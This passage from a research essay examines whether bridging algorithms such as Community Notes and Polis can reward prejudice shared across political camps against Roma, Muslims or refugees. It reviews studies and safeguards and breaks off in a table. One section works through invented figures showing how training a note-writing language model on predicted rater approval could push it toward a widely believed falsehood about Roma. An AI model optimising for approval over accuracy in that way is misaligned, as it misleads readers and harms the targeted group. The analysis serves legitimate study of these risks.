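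Skepticism about immigration isn't hatred of immigrants. The designers filtered out posts that were strongly partisan, conspiratorial or written to provoke outrage, but they had no separate filter for hostile claims about a group. A calm post in which a liberal repeats a false statistic about migrant crime would fit the examples well. Liberals would also find it more persuasive than the same claim from a conservative, which is why the designers wanted posts like the examples.

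The ranker that moved down toxic content looked for attacks on groups. It used classifiers from Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for insults and other qualities, and combined their scores with fixed weights. Six good qualities, including reasoning and personal story, could each add at most 1/6 of a point. Stereotyping and fearmongering could each subtract at most 1/6, an attack on someone's identity at most 1/8, and scapegoating at most 1/18.

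With these weights, a well-written post can make up for prejudice. Suppose a post tells a vivid story about a theft and blames immigrants in general. With 0.8 for reasoning and 0.8 for personal story, it gains 0.27 points. With 0.8 for stereotyping, 0.8 for scapegoating and 0.5 for identity attack, it loses 0.24. The post ends up slightly above a bland one that scores zero on everything. An open slur with no redeeming qualities would go straight to the bottom. (The scores for the post are invented, but the weights are the researchers' own.)

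This ranker did reduce polarization, and Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting some content may matter as well as promoting good content. But they couldn't statistically distinguish its effect from that of the version without demotions. They left analysis of the toxicity of the posts people saw to a companion study, so the published results don't show whether participants saw fewer attacks on minorities.

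The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team collected 196 million items from participants' feeds, along with 84 million likes, shares and other reactions. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's summary for general readers, says that the team had not yet analyzed the text and planned to release the data after anonymizing them. Someone could then compare the posts about immigrants or Muslims that Diverse Approval inserted with the posts it removed.

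### Random posts in India

An experiment in India measured content hostile to a minority, but it didn't test bridging. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a video platform similar to TikTok, called TipTop in the paper, that has about 200 million users. The platform replaced personalized recommendations with randomly picked posts for two million randomly chosen users. Another six million kept the normal feed as a control group.

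Kalra combined two automatic labels to find posts that attack or threaten India's Muslims. A post counted if TipTop classed it as political and Perspective classed it as toxic, meaning likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is a practical way to search millions of posts, but on its own it could also catch abuse of a politician and miss a politely worded lie about Muslims.

Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts in a month than the control group, which averaged 19. Part of the decline came from people using the platform less. They spent 35% less time on it and viewed 35 fewer posts of all kinds than the control group's average of 247. These averages imply that toxic posts fell from about 7.7% of what people viewed to about 6.5%, which makes the feed itself roughly 15% less toxic.

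The effect also depended on what people had watched before. Among those who had seen the most toxic content, exposure fell by 49% from an average of 38 toxic posts. Exposure rose from about 10 toxic posts to 13 among those who had seen the least, because the algorithm had previously kept such posts out of their feeds.

The second result matters for bridging because basic bridging gives each item one score for everybody. Personalized ranking may show hostile posts mainly to people who like them and spare others, including some members of the target group. If a post attacking Muslims scored well because supporters of rival parties approved of it, a feed ranked only by that score would show it to Muslims too. They would be more likely to see the attack than with personalized ranking, but would also have more chances to object to it.

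Random selection ignores approval, so it is a useful baseline for bridging. Bridging should show fewer anti-Muslim posts than a random feed if the main parties' supporters disagree about Muslims, but it could show more if they share the hostility. Kalra's experiment didn't score posts by who approved of them, so it is not possible to tell from its data which would happen on TipTop.

Changing the feed had less effect on what people shared. Users with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but they became 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. In Kalra's model of their behavior, cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. A survey after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points.

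Users who had watched the most toxic content also cut back on TipTop more than others and reported spending more time on other platforms. A bridging system that did filter out hostile posts might therefore make one platform safer without reducing how much hostility its former users see overall. A prejudice is also unlikely to fade quickly just because a ranking system has stopped rewarding it.

### Who recognizes a post as hateful

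A bridging system promotes a hostile item only if people on both sides approve of the item itself, which is the second of the four conditions. The experiments above didn't collect separate reactions to hostile posts from the left, the right and the target group. Studies of how people label toxic language come closer, because different people judge the same text.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies in which politically and demographically diverse participants rated the toxicity of posts, some of which contained anti-Black language. More conservative participants and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic.

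The difference between liberals and conservatives is reassuring for bridging in the United States, because it would lower an anti-Black post's score. But the studies also linked leniency to racist beliefs. If those beliefs make people lenient, and both the left and the right in another country hold similar beliefs about Roma, raters on both sides could be lenient about an anti-Roma post. The studies found associations, so they can't establish that the beliefs caused the ratings, and prejudice against Roma may not work the same way.

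Sap and colleagues also found that conservative participants and those with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, as toxic. This matters because bridging can also fail a minority by withholding an item that defends it. A correction may get low ratings partly because raters on one side dislike how its author writes, even when the facts are right. Rewriting it in a more formal style might help it pass, but then the people who know most about a rumor would have to write in a style that isn't their own to correct it.

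These findings apply to automatic classifiers too. Google's developers trained the Perspective classifiers for qualities such as compassion and stereotyping on people's ratings of nearly 12,000 online comments. If most raters see nothing wrong with a common remark about a minority, a classifier trained on their answers is likely to fail to flag it.

A rater who decides that a post about Roma isn't toxic may still scroll past without liking it, which gives a bridging system nothing to reward. Leniency among both left and right raters therefore makes approval from both sides possible but doesn't show that it would occur.

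In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could show the same posts to supporters of rival parties and to members of the target group, and offer the buttons that platforms use, such as "like", "helpful" and "report". In a country where both sides dislike Roma, the posts might include an open slur, a misleading crime statistic in polite wording and an accurate correction of that statistic. With 400 people on each side, the margin of error for each side's approval would be about five percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether a hostile post comes close to the 80% average approval that a note needs in the simplified Community Notes example, and whether the correction does better.

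## Observation of deployed systems: Community Notes and Polis

X publishes the text of every Community Note, the ratings it received and its final status. Researchers can therefore study millions of judgments from a working bridging system without recruiting raters or inventing posts. But X identifies contributors only by pseudonymous codes, so the data don't show how Roma, Muslim or refugee raters voted. Any hostility that left and right share has to be inferred from which notes divide raters and which don't.

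### The divide that Community Notes finds

A prejudice that left and right share can raise a note's score only if the model's viewpoint factor tracks a disagreement other than the one over that prejudice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined what the factor tracks in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Poland. They estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament each account follows, then compared these estimates with the model's factors. In all 13 countries, the factor matched the main ideological divide in political networks on X. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democrats had factors on the other.

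Community Notes therefore finds the divide its designers wanted it to bridge. In Poland, Pew found that majorities on both the left and the right viewed Muslims unfavorably, so bridging that divide could help a note hostile to Muslims if raters resemble the people Pew interviewed.

Most notes never appear in public. By March 2025, X had published about 12% of the notes that called a post misleading and had rejected about 3%. The other 85% never received enough ratings from diverse contributors for a decision. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes about elections were published less often than other notes in all four campaigns they examined. In the United States in 2024, for example, X published 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the figure was 39%.

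Raters on both sides welcome a scam warning because almost nobody wants to be cheated. A correction that only one side wants to hear divides them, much as a note about an election does.

Many false posts never get a proposed note. X users can request a note on a post, but contributors proposed one for only 12.5% of the posts with a request. Nearly four in five of the posts with a request had just one. A refugee who recognizes a false story about her neighborhood may be the only person to request a note.

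### A second axis of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether a single axis can describe how raters disagree. They refitted the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, giving each rater and note a position on two axes instead of one.

To find out how many axes the data support, they hid 2% of the ratings and measured how well the model predicted them. They ran the full comparison on a smaller release of the data because X had replaced the original release. With ratings between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they randomly shuffled the ratings among the same pairs of raters and notes, the model predicted the hidden ratings no better with two axes than with none, so the second axis reflects a real pattern.

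Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether the second axis merely separates one subject from another. They estimated raters' positions from eight topics and used them to predict ratings on two topics they had left out, COVID and Ukraine. For both, the second axis reduced the prediction error more than the first did. Raters therefore differ in some way that carries over across subjects and that left and right don't capture.

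They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, mainly because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They didn't measure trust directly, and they acknowledge that part of the axis may reflect region or language. The test with the omitted topics doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because the second dimension it recovered matched the main model's second axis only weakly.

X publishes a smaller share of the notes that divide raters on the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings, kept the fifth that divided left and right the least, and sorted those into five groups by how much they divided raters on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the least divisive group and 11.7% in the most divisive. The 100-rating minimum makes the comparison fairer, because notes that divide raters on the second axis attract fewer ratings. Without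 a minimum, the shares were 45.8% and 2.7%.

Adding the second axis to X's model would not by itself get these notes published. Their intercepts are low in both versions, falling from about 0.80 in the least divisive group to below 0.60 in the most divisive. (These values are on a different scale from X's threshold of 0.40.) Some of the notes may be less helpful. Beyond the one-axis version, the two-axis version shows only that raters at one end of the second axis support them.

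This result is partly reassuring for minorities. The one-axis model had no axis for the disagreement but still gave these notes low intercepts, presumably because many raters rejected them. A large group's objections can therefore hold a note back even if the model doesn't represent what the objectors have in common, but a group that makes up 3% of raters is too small to have the same effect.

Such a group is also unlikely to get an axis of its own. The second axis reduced squared error by about 0.011 and the third by about 0.0004. The invented group in the theory section made up 3% of raters and had strong views on 1% of notes. An axis for that group could reduce squared error by at most about 0.00024, a little over half the gain from the third axis. Andreou and Sirivianos consider even the third axis marginal and possibly a result of overfitting, so a designer who followed their test would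 probably stop adding axes before one represented the group.

The study did not examine any particular minority, so it can't show that X has overlooked one. Its second axis describes a disagreement among very large numbers of people worldwide. A division over Roma might be clear in one country's ratings but disappear in a model of the whole platform.

### Immigration as a divided topic

The same study sorted notes into ten topics by keyword. In the table, "left-right division" is the average distance of a topic's notes from zero on the first axis.

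| Topic | Notes | Left-right division | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 26,955 | 0.530 | 6.7% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 0.495 | 7.4% |
| Climate | 12,247 | 0.483 | 8.7% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 0.438 | 9.0% |
| Guns | 11,640 | 0.431 | 11.3% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 0.403 | 6.3% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 0.307 | 12.6% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 0.284 | 21.7% |
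| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 0.267 | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 0.253 | 22.2% |

Immigration divides raters more than any other topic, and almost entirely along the first axis. If left and right shared a hostility to immigrants, notes that expressed it would lie close to zero on that axis. The division is therefore evidence against shared hostility to immigrants in general, at least among the people who rate these notes. This agrees with the surveys from France and Britain, where left and right were far apart on refugees.

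The low published share is less encouraging, because one hostile side can block a correction by itself. About 93% of immigration notes went unpublished, and we can't tell from the table how many of those were accurate corrections.

The keywords limit what the table can show about other groups. They are mostly English and cover only 21% of all notes. The immigration list includes "migrant", "border" and "asylum" but not "refugee", and no list includes Roma, Muslims or sex workers. A Czech note about Roma would most likely be among the other 79%, which Andreou and Sirivianos labeled "Other" and left out of the table. Each note also counts toward only one topic, and elections are matched first, so a note about migrants voting illegally would probably count as an election note.

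An average can also hide exceptions. Immigration could divide raters overall while a few hundred notes about one nationality pleased both sides.

### Small language communities

To be published, a Community Note needs enough raters as well as agreement among them. Andreou and Sirivianos found 1,921 notes in Greek script, less than 0.1% of the total. These notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. When the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so most of the gap comes from a shortage of ratings rather than from how the model scores Greek notes.

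Of the ten language communities the researchers compared, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the adjustment, at 9.3%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Korean had only 916 notes, but X published 14.2% of them even before the adjustment. The language counts are approximate because the researchers identified languages by script and accented letters.

Turkish notes are more relevant to shared hostility, because supporters of rival parties in Turkey agreed on sending Syrians home. X published 13.2% of the roughly 134,000 Turkish notes, which is above the overall rate, so a shortage of raters is unlikely to keep a Turkish note against Syrians from being published. Many Syrians would find it easier to reply in Arabic, but Arabic notes had a median of only 18 ratings, and people who read only Turkish could not judge them.

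X makes some allowance for small communities. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes five scoring models that X uses for different regions, languages and topics. The models for newer regions and for languages other than English make it easier for a note to reach "helpful" status. This would help hostile notes about Roma as well as corrections. The allowance doesn't reach every community, since none of the 149 published Greek notes got their status from the models for particular language groups.

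Andreou and Sirivianos advise recruiting more raters in small languages and warn against lowering the threshold further, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small community. Recruiting more Greek raters would produce more decisions on Greek notes, but it would not give Roma in Greece a larger share of the ratings unless X also recruited among Roma.

### Raters who disagree with the outcome

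The Roma contributor in the section on theory lost all her ratings because too many disagreed with the notes' final status. In September 2022, Twitter gave contributors another reason to agree with the final status. Their rating score now goes up when a rating matches it and down when it doesn't, and new contributors must reach a score of five before they can write notes. A new contributor who keeps objecting to a shared prejudice may therefore never earn the right to write one.

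*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) studied what happened after this change. It uses "minority" to mean the smaller of the two viewpoint camps, not an ethnic or social minority. After the change, the smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its remaining members were closer to the center on average. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial topics also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

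One would expect these changes if people had begun to rate notes the way they thought others would. But the study compares periods, and other changes at about the same time could have affected the results. Twitter began showing notes to all its American users in October 2022 and relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the time of the new scores. The shifts were larger among established raters than among newcomers, which makes a change in who took part a less likely explanation.

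Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the incentive with a simple formula:

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and is lower the more a rater cares about matching the outcome. Suppose a Roma contributor would honestly give a hostile note 0 but expects it to end up at 0.9. If ρ is one half, the formula gives 0.45, and the closest button is "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5.

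Members of the target group are much less able to block a hostile note if they compromise and rate it "somewhat helpful" instead of 0. In the simplified Community Notes example, they could block the note with ratings of 0 if they made up more than 11% of raters. If they all chose "somewhat helpful", they would need to make up more than 25%.

One proposed method weights raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the outcome. The model predicts each rating from the rater's leniency and viewpoint, then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to the predictions. Consistent members of the smaller camp keep their influence because the model predicts their disagreement. On Community Notes data, the method reduced the median prediction error by 28%.

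It would probably not protect a group without its own axis. Suppose the model's predictions are off by 0.2 for most people's ratings and for six of the Roma contributor's ten. Her other four ratings are on notes about Roma, and the model misses those by 0.9 because nothing in her other ratings explains them. Her average squared error is then 0.348, compared with 0.04 for most people, so the formula would give her ratings about a ninth as much weight as theirs, just as it would for a careless rater with the same error. The model would adjust her leniency somewhat, which would reduce the difference.

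A filter based on agreement also works poorly against prejudice when the prejudice is common. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated raters who tried to suppress helpful notes. When these made up 5% to 20% of all raters, depending on how polarized the others were, they completely degraded the system, and the filter could no longer identify them. If they coordinated, they could suppress targeted notes and leave most others unaffected. Simulated raters are simpler than real ones, but the result suggests that the filter could exclude a few Roma raters who object to a prejudice and miss many more people who share it.

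Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 10% of raters contributed 61.5% of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports a similar concentration and finds that raters keep returning to posts by the same people. A politician who often attacks refugees may therefore face mostly the same raters each time, and whether they include any refugees could depend on a handful of people.

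### Before and after the switch to bridging

Community Notes used a form of majority rule until 28 February 2022, when it switched to bridging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 English-language notes and 4,367 contributors.

The two camps became less distinct after the switch, both in the model's estimates of where people stood and in whose notes they rated favorably. A score for how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Negative relationships between contributors rose from 32% to 39% of the total, so people rejected each other's notes more often, but less along party lines. The results were similar among contributors who took part in both periods.

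This is encouraging for bridging's main purpose, though the study can't establish that the new algorithm caused the change, and it doesn't show whether minorities were better off. As in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the scores could also improve if left and right had started blaming someone else instead of each other, and Bertani and colleagues did not break their results down by topic.

Ten people judged the quality of each of 160 randomly chosen notes. The average score rose from 15.5 before the switch to 28.8 after it, but the difference could be due to chance. These people could also have shared the raters' prejudices.

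The estimates of people's positions also exclude most people who rated notes. After the switch, 12,813 people submitted ratings, but only 2,171 remained after the system removed those with fewer than ten ratings and those who disagreed too often with the consensus. A small group whose members left or failed the filter would be missing from the estimates.

The period that Bertani and colleagues studied ends on 30 September 2022, the day before the cutoff that Alimohammadi and colleagues used. Both teams found that raters' estimated positions moved closer together after a change in the rules. Bertani and colleagues interpret this as a decline in polarization, while Alimohammadi and colleagues attribute it to people hiding their disagreement to protect their standing. Ratings alone can't show whether people's opinions changed.

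### Individual notes and Polis statements

There is little evidence about individual notes that attacked a minority and passed, or defended one and failed. Andreou and Sirivianos classify notes by topic, Alimohammadi and colleagues classify them by how controversial they are, and Bertani and colleagues don't classify them by content. None of these studies labels notes as attacking or defending a minority, so they can't show how often such notes pass or fail.

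*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) analyzed a year of data from X and found the system widely trusted, but often slow and of limited use against harmful or polarizing content. Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* describes a study of the volunteers' work and the published notes, and questions whether such a system should aim for consensus at all. These criticisms make it plausible that notes defending minorities often fail. But X gives the same status, "needs more ratings", to notes that raters ignored and notes on which they couldn't agree, so the status doesn't show whether a note failed because raters disagreed.

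Much of the data needed for a proper search is already public. The topic table implies that X published about 1,800 immigration notes and left about 25,000 unpublished. Researchers could ask readers, including immigrants, to mark which notes make hostile claims about immigrants and which correct them. They could then compare the unpublished corrections with notes on other subjects that had similar sources and numbers of ratings. If the corrections did worse because one side consistently rejected them, that would be good evidence that bridging keeps them from being published. Turkish notes about Syrians would be a better place to look for hostile notes that were published.

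There is even less evidence for Polis. Blair and colleagues worked from public Polis datasets, so outsiders can recalculate the scores from real votes. They could check whether high-scoring statements about a minority would still rank as high if the minority counted as a separate group, but only if the organizers asked participants which group they belonged to. The closest match so far is the Turkish statement about sending Syrians home, but it comes from an opinion poll, where nobody had to defend it to other participants or use it to make policy.

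### From notes to ordinary posts

In its 2025 pilot for ordinary posts, X picked posts by their early likes and then asked selected contributors for their opinions. A shared prejudice would probably get through the first step more easily than through Community Notes, where raters can mark a note down for a poor source or biased wording.

Likes also don't record objections, so a Roma user who is appalled by a post looks the same as someone who scrolled past it. If 5% of left-wing viewers and 5% of right-wing viewers like a joke about Roma, the joke could appear to have modest appeal on both sides, however many other viewers hated it. The second step could correct this if it let contributors object and if they included people from the target group. The choice of contributors is especially important because X plans to build an algorithm from their answers, and the algorithm would apply their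 judgments to posts they had never seen.

### Training language models on predicted approval

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate the notes. The team, which includes staff from X's Community Notes, expects the models to cover far more posts than volunteers can, and faster.

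Li and colleagues also suggest training the models on the ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A second model would learn to predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The system would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept and reward the writing model for drafts with high expected intercepts.

A shared prejudice would affect the reward through the predicted ratings. Suppose a post blames Roma for a series of thefts, and the writing model produces two drafts. One says accurately that the police have identified no suspects. The other says that Roma are known to commit most thefts in the area, which is false but widely believed. From past ratings, the second model predicts that the accurate draft would score 0.8 on the left and 0.3 on the right, and that the false one would score 0.85 on both sides. If baseline and leniency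 total 0.4, as in the earlier examples, the accurate draft earns a reward of 0.15 and the false one 0.45.

One standard form of this training multiplies the odds of writing one draft instead of the other by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. With Δ at 0.30 and β at 0.1, the odds of the false draft rise about twentyfold. A model that originally chose it 5% of the time would choose it about 51% of the time, although nobody had told it anything about Roma.

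Also predicting Roma users' ratings would help only a little if those ratings counted in proportion to the number of Roma users. If Roma users make up 3% of raters and rate the accurate draft 1 and the false draft 0, the difference in reward falls to about 0.26, and the model still chooses the false draft about 42% of the time. The predictions for Roma users would also be less reliable, because the system would have few of their ratings to learn from.

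These figures are invented, and Li and colleagues present a proposal, not an experiment. Developers usually train language models to avoid hateful claims, so a real model might start well below 5% or resist the change. But a polite falsehood that many people believe is enough for the example to work. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a model could learn to produce persuasive but inaccurate notes if people's ratings don't fully track accuracy.

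They rely on human raters to catch such notes, which works for errors that people on at least one side recognize. But here the model would have learned the falsehood from the raters' own preferences. They also suggest adapting already approved notes for similar posts. If software reused a volunteer's approved but hostile note this way, it could appear under every post about a theft instead of just one.

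They also suggest having two AI systems argue for and against a note before people rate it. The debate could show that no police figures support the false claim about Roma. Raters would then know that the note was unsupported, and some who had believed the claim might rate the note differently.

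## Safeguards: what could be added to bridging, and at what cost

Designers can protect a target group by removing hostile items before scoring, changing how the system counts ratings, reserving space for minority views, or not using bridging in some places. Most of these measures help with only one of bridging's two failures, which are promoting hostile items and withholding corrections.

### A content rule applied before bridging

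A content rule can remove a hostile item before raters on either side reward it. It does not help a correction that one side rejects, and it can make corrections rarer. When Meta's software predicts that a post breaks the rules, Meta shows the post less often to contributors looking for posts to annotate. The Oversight Board points out that these may be the posts that most need a note.

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that Community Notes would replace professional fact-checking in the United States. It loosened its hate speech rules the same day. According to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), the new rules dropped every mention of the offline violence such speech can lead to. They also expressly allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta holds notes to the same standards as posts, so a note could presumably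 make this claim too.

Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would drop restrictions on topics like immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse", and cited recent elections. This reasoning weakens the content rule as a safeguard against shared hostility, because a rule that is relaxed when hostility becomes mainstream stops protecting a minority in the same situation where bridging fails to protect it. Immigration still divides the American left and right, so bridging may hold back some of the posts that Meta's rule now allows. It could not hold back posts attacking Roma in a country where the mainstream on both sides dislikes them.

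Since then, researchers have mostly measured abuse of politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of Congress, comparing the six months before the change with the six months after. The counts below come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, and the last column adjusts them for the growth in total comments.

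| Type of comment | Before | After | Change in number | Change in share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hate, including slurs | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | No change |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times | |

Nearly half of the headline increase in hate therefore came from an increase in the total number of comments. Meta had started recommending political posts more actively during the same period, which probably explains much of that growth. The rest came from a rise in the share of comments that were hateful, from about 0.3% to 0.5%. This is consistent with weaker enforcement, since Meta halved the amount of harmful content that its software removed without a user report, but the new audience for political posts may also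 have been angrier than the old one. The language models that classified the comments were right about 79% of the time, but their errors matter less for the comparison if they were similar in both periods.

The same difficulty applies to ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025). ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, counted antisemitic comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. The antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30 after 4 February 2025, but comments of all kinds rose eightfold. ADL describes the proportion of antisemitic comments as relatively consistent.

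Meta's own figures look better. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes the prevalence of violating content as steady in most areas in the first half of 2026, but this measure covers only content that breaks Meta's current rules. A post calling gay people mentally ill could spread widely without raising that figure, because Meta no longer treats the claim as a violation.

Two other sources are closer to the experience of minorities but have weaknesses as evidence about the change. *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, a survey by three campaign groups, found that most respondents from groups Meta's policy is meant to protect felt less safe than before, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. People who already opposed the change may have been more likely to respond. Instagram removed only 7% of the 253 hateful or extremist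 accounts and posts that ADL researchers reported to it in early 2026, according to Israel National News. But ADL had found in 2024 that Meta's platforms acted on none of the antisemitic content it reported as an ordinary user, so enforcement was already weak before the rules changed.

The figures suggest that a content rule protects people only as far as a company enforces it. They don't isolate the effect of Meta's looser rules on immigration and gender, and no one appears to have measured how many posts or notes about immigrants Meta would have removed under the old wording.

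Strict enforcement can also harm minorities. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, noted reports that Meta's moderation mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Research has also found that automatic classifiers disproportionately flag comments about experiences of racism. Meta considers reducing such mistakes a main benefit of its new approach, and by August 2025 it reported cutting them by more than 75% in the United States (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025). That figure doesn't show whether Meta judged posts better or simply removed fewer of them, since either would reduce mistaken removals.

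### Counting the target group as its own side

If a bridging system counts the target group's approval separately, a hostile item needs approval from the people it attacks, as in the Polis example with three groups. This does not help a correction that the right rejects, because the right can still block it.

Konya and colleagues' dialogue, which counted Palestinian citizens of Israel separately, shows that the method can work with about a hundred invited peacebuilders. A platform with millions of users it doesn't know would first have to find out who belongs to the group, and many members have good reasons not to tell it. Rohingya who refused the government's identity card would probably also be wary of registering their ethnicity with a platform, and American sex workers who registered as such would be creating a list of people the police could arrest.

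Promising anonymity may not reassure members of the minority. The Oversight Board warns that someone could infer contributors' identities from their behavior, and that data on who rates what may reveal political opinions. Meta stores contributor accounts separately from user profiles, but the Board did not receive enough technical detail to judge whether this would protect people from a hostile government. A platform could guess who belongs to the minority from language or social contacts instead of asking, but this would take the choice away from members and misclassify some of them.

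Another problem is that a small minority would supply few ratings. The median note on X has 37 ratings. A group that makes up 3% of raters would supply about one of them, so a single person would often decide for the whole group. Getting five ratings from its members would take about 167 ratings in total if they rated as often as everyone else. X could instead invite members to rate notes about their group, but they would then be reading attacks on themselves, unpaid, for the benefit of a company. In a comment to the Board, Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis describe rating as "data labor" that platforms may extract disproportionately from marginalized communities.

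A small group is also easy to take over. Suppose 30 of 1,000 raters are Roma. If 31 of the other 970 falsely claim to be Roma, they form a majority of the group and can approve hostile notes in its name. That is about 3% of the other raters, far fewer than it would take to take over the left or the right. Stricter checks would keep out more impostors but also require more personal information from genuine members. Community organizations could vouch for people instead, but that would give them power over who may speak for the group.

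Finally, a veto could block fair criticism as well as prejudice. Roma raters might block an accurate note about a Roma politician's misuse of public money, and a religious minority's leaders could organize their followers to block notes from women who criticize those leaders. A milder version would send a note for human review when the group it concerns rejects it. People who falsely claim to belong to the group could then delay a note but not decide its outcome, though the platform would need reviewers who know the language and the group.

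### Adding axes to the model

A model with several axes infers viewpoints from ratings, so it seems not to require asking contributors who they are. Experts told the Oversight Board that nothing technical prevents Community Notes from accounting for several divisions at once, and the Board considers this a possible way to reduce the danger to minorities. One expert also explained that a single axis might miss what matters. Even in a country with a well-known divide between liberals and conservatives, contributors might disagree most about notes on memes or a soccer star, and the algorithm would then bridge that disagreement.

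The Board mentions evidence from a group of South Asian organizations that X's notes in India have harmed people by favoring the majority's view. Political divisions there overlap with religion, caste, language and ethnicity. The Board does not describe the individual notes, and it considers the evidence too limited to show how common the problem is.

Adding axes would not automatically produce one for a small target group, since even the third axis that Andreou and Sirivianos tried on X added almost nothing. Designers would have to help the software find the group, for instance by fitting a separate model to notes about it, as X already does for certain topics.

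Modeling only the notes about a minority could make a large difference. For the invented group in the section on theory, an axis for the group could add up to a hundred times as much as in a model of all notes. That maximum is about twice what the second axis added on X. But each rater would have rated far fewer of these notes, so raters' positions would be harder to estimate, and someone would have to decide which notes are about Roma. There appears to be no published test of this approach.

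X would then need a rule that uses the new axis. The obvious choice is to copy its existing limit on the viewpoint factor and withhold notes that lean too far toward either end. This would block notes hostile to Roma that Roma raters reject and others approve. It would also block corrections that Roma raters welcome and most others reject, because they lean just as far the other way, so corrections would become even harder to publish.

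A limit that applied only to notes leaning against the group would solve this, but it would also remove the symmetry that makes bridging look neutral. Any extra condition also reduces the number of published notes, which is already low. Meta reported in September 2025 that it published only about 6% of proposed notes.

### Guaranteeing minorities some of the space

The safeguards so far apply to each item separately. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, instead set a condition on the whole list of comments that a platform highlights. The condition, called justified representation, comes from the theory of elections, where it prevents a majority from filling every seat on a committee.

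Suppose a platform has n users and k slots for comments. A group can claim representation if it has at least n/k members and all of them approve of the same comment. The platform must choose comments so that every such group has at least one member who approves of a comment on the list. Among the lists that meet this condition, it picks the one with the highest total score, which can measure engagement, diverse approval or anything else.

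With 100 users and six slots, n/k is 16.7, so a group needs 17 members to be guaranteed representation. A group of ten would need a list of at least ten slots, and a group of three would need at least 34 slots. Nobody has to state their ethnicity or religion, because the groups consist of people who approve of the same comment.

The guarantee becomes stronger as the list gets longer. With ten slots, a united group of ten is guaranteed only that at least one member will like something on the list. With 20 slots, a united group needs only five members to qualify. If five of the ten liked nothing on the list, the guarantee would be broken for those five, so at least six of the ten must like something on it.

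The target group's allies also count toward a claim to representation. In the Polis example, 37 of the 100 voters agreed with the statement supporting the group, more than enough for a claim when there are six slots. But if most of those 37 also like a comment about bus fares, the platform can meet the condition by showing that comment and leaving out the statement supporting the group.

Revel and colleagues tested the method on two online discussions about campus protests and the right to assemble, each with about 300 participants on Remesh. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments, first by score alone and then with the guarantee. The table shows how many participants approved of none of the eight. The "price" is the total score of the unrestricted list divided by that of the representative list, so 1.06 means the unrestricted list scored 6% higher.

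| What the score measures | Unrepresented, by score alone | Unrepresented, with the guarantee | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
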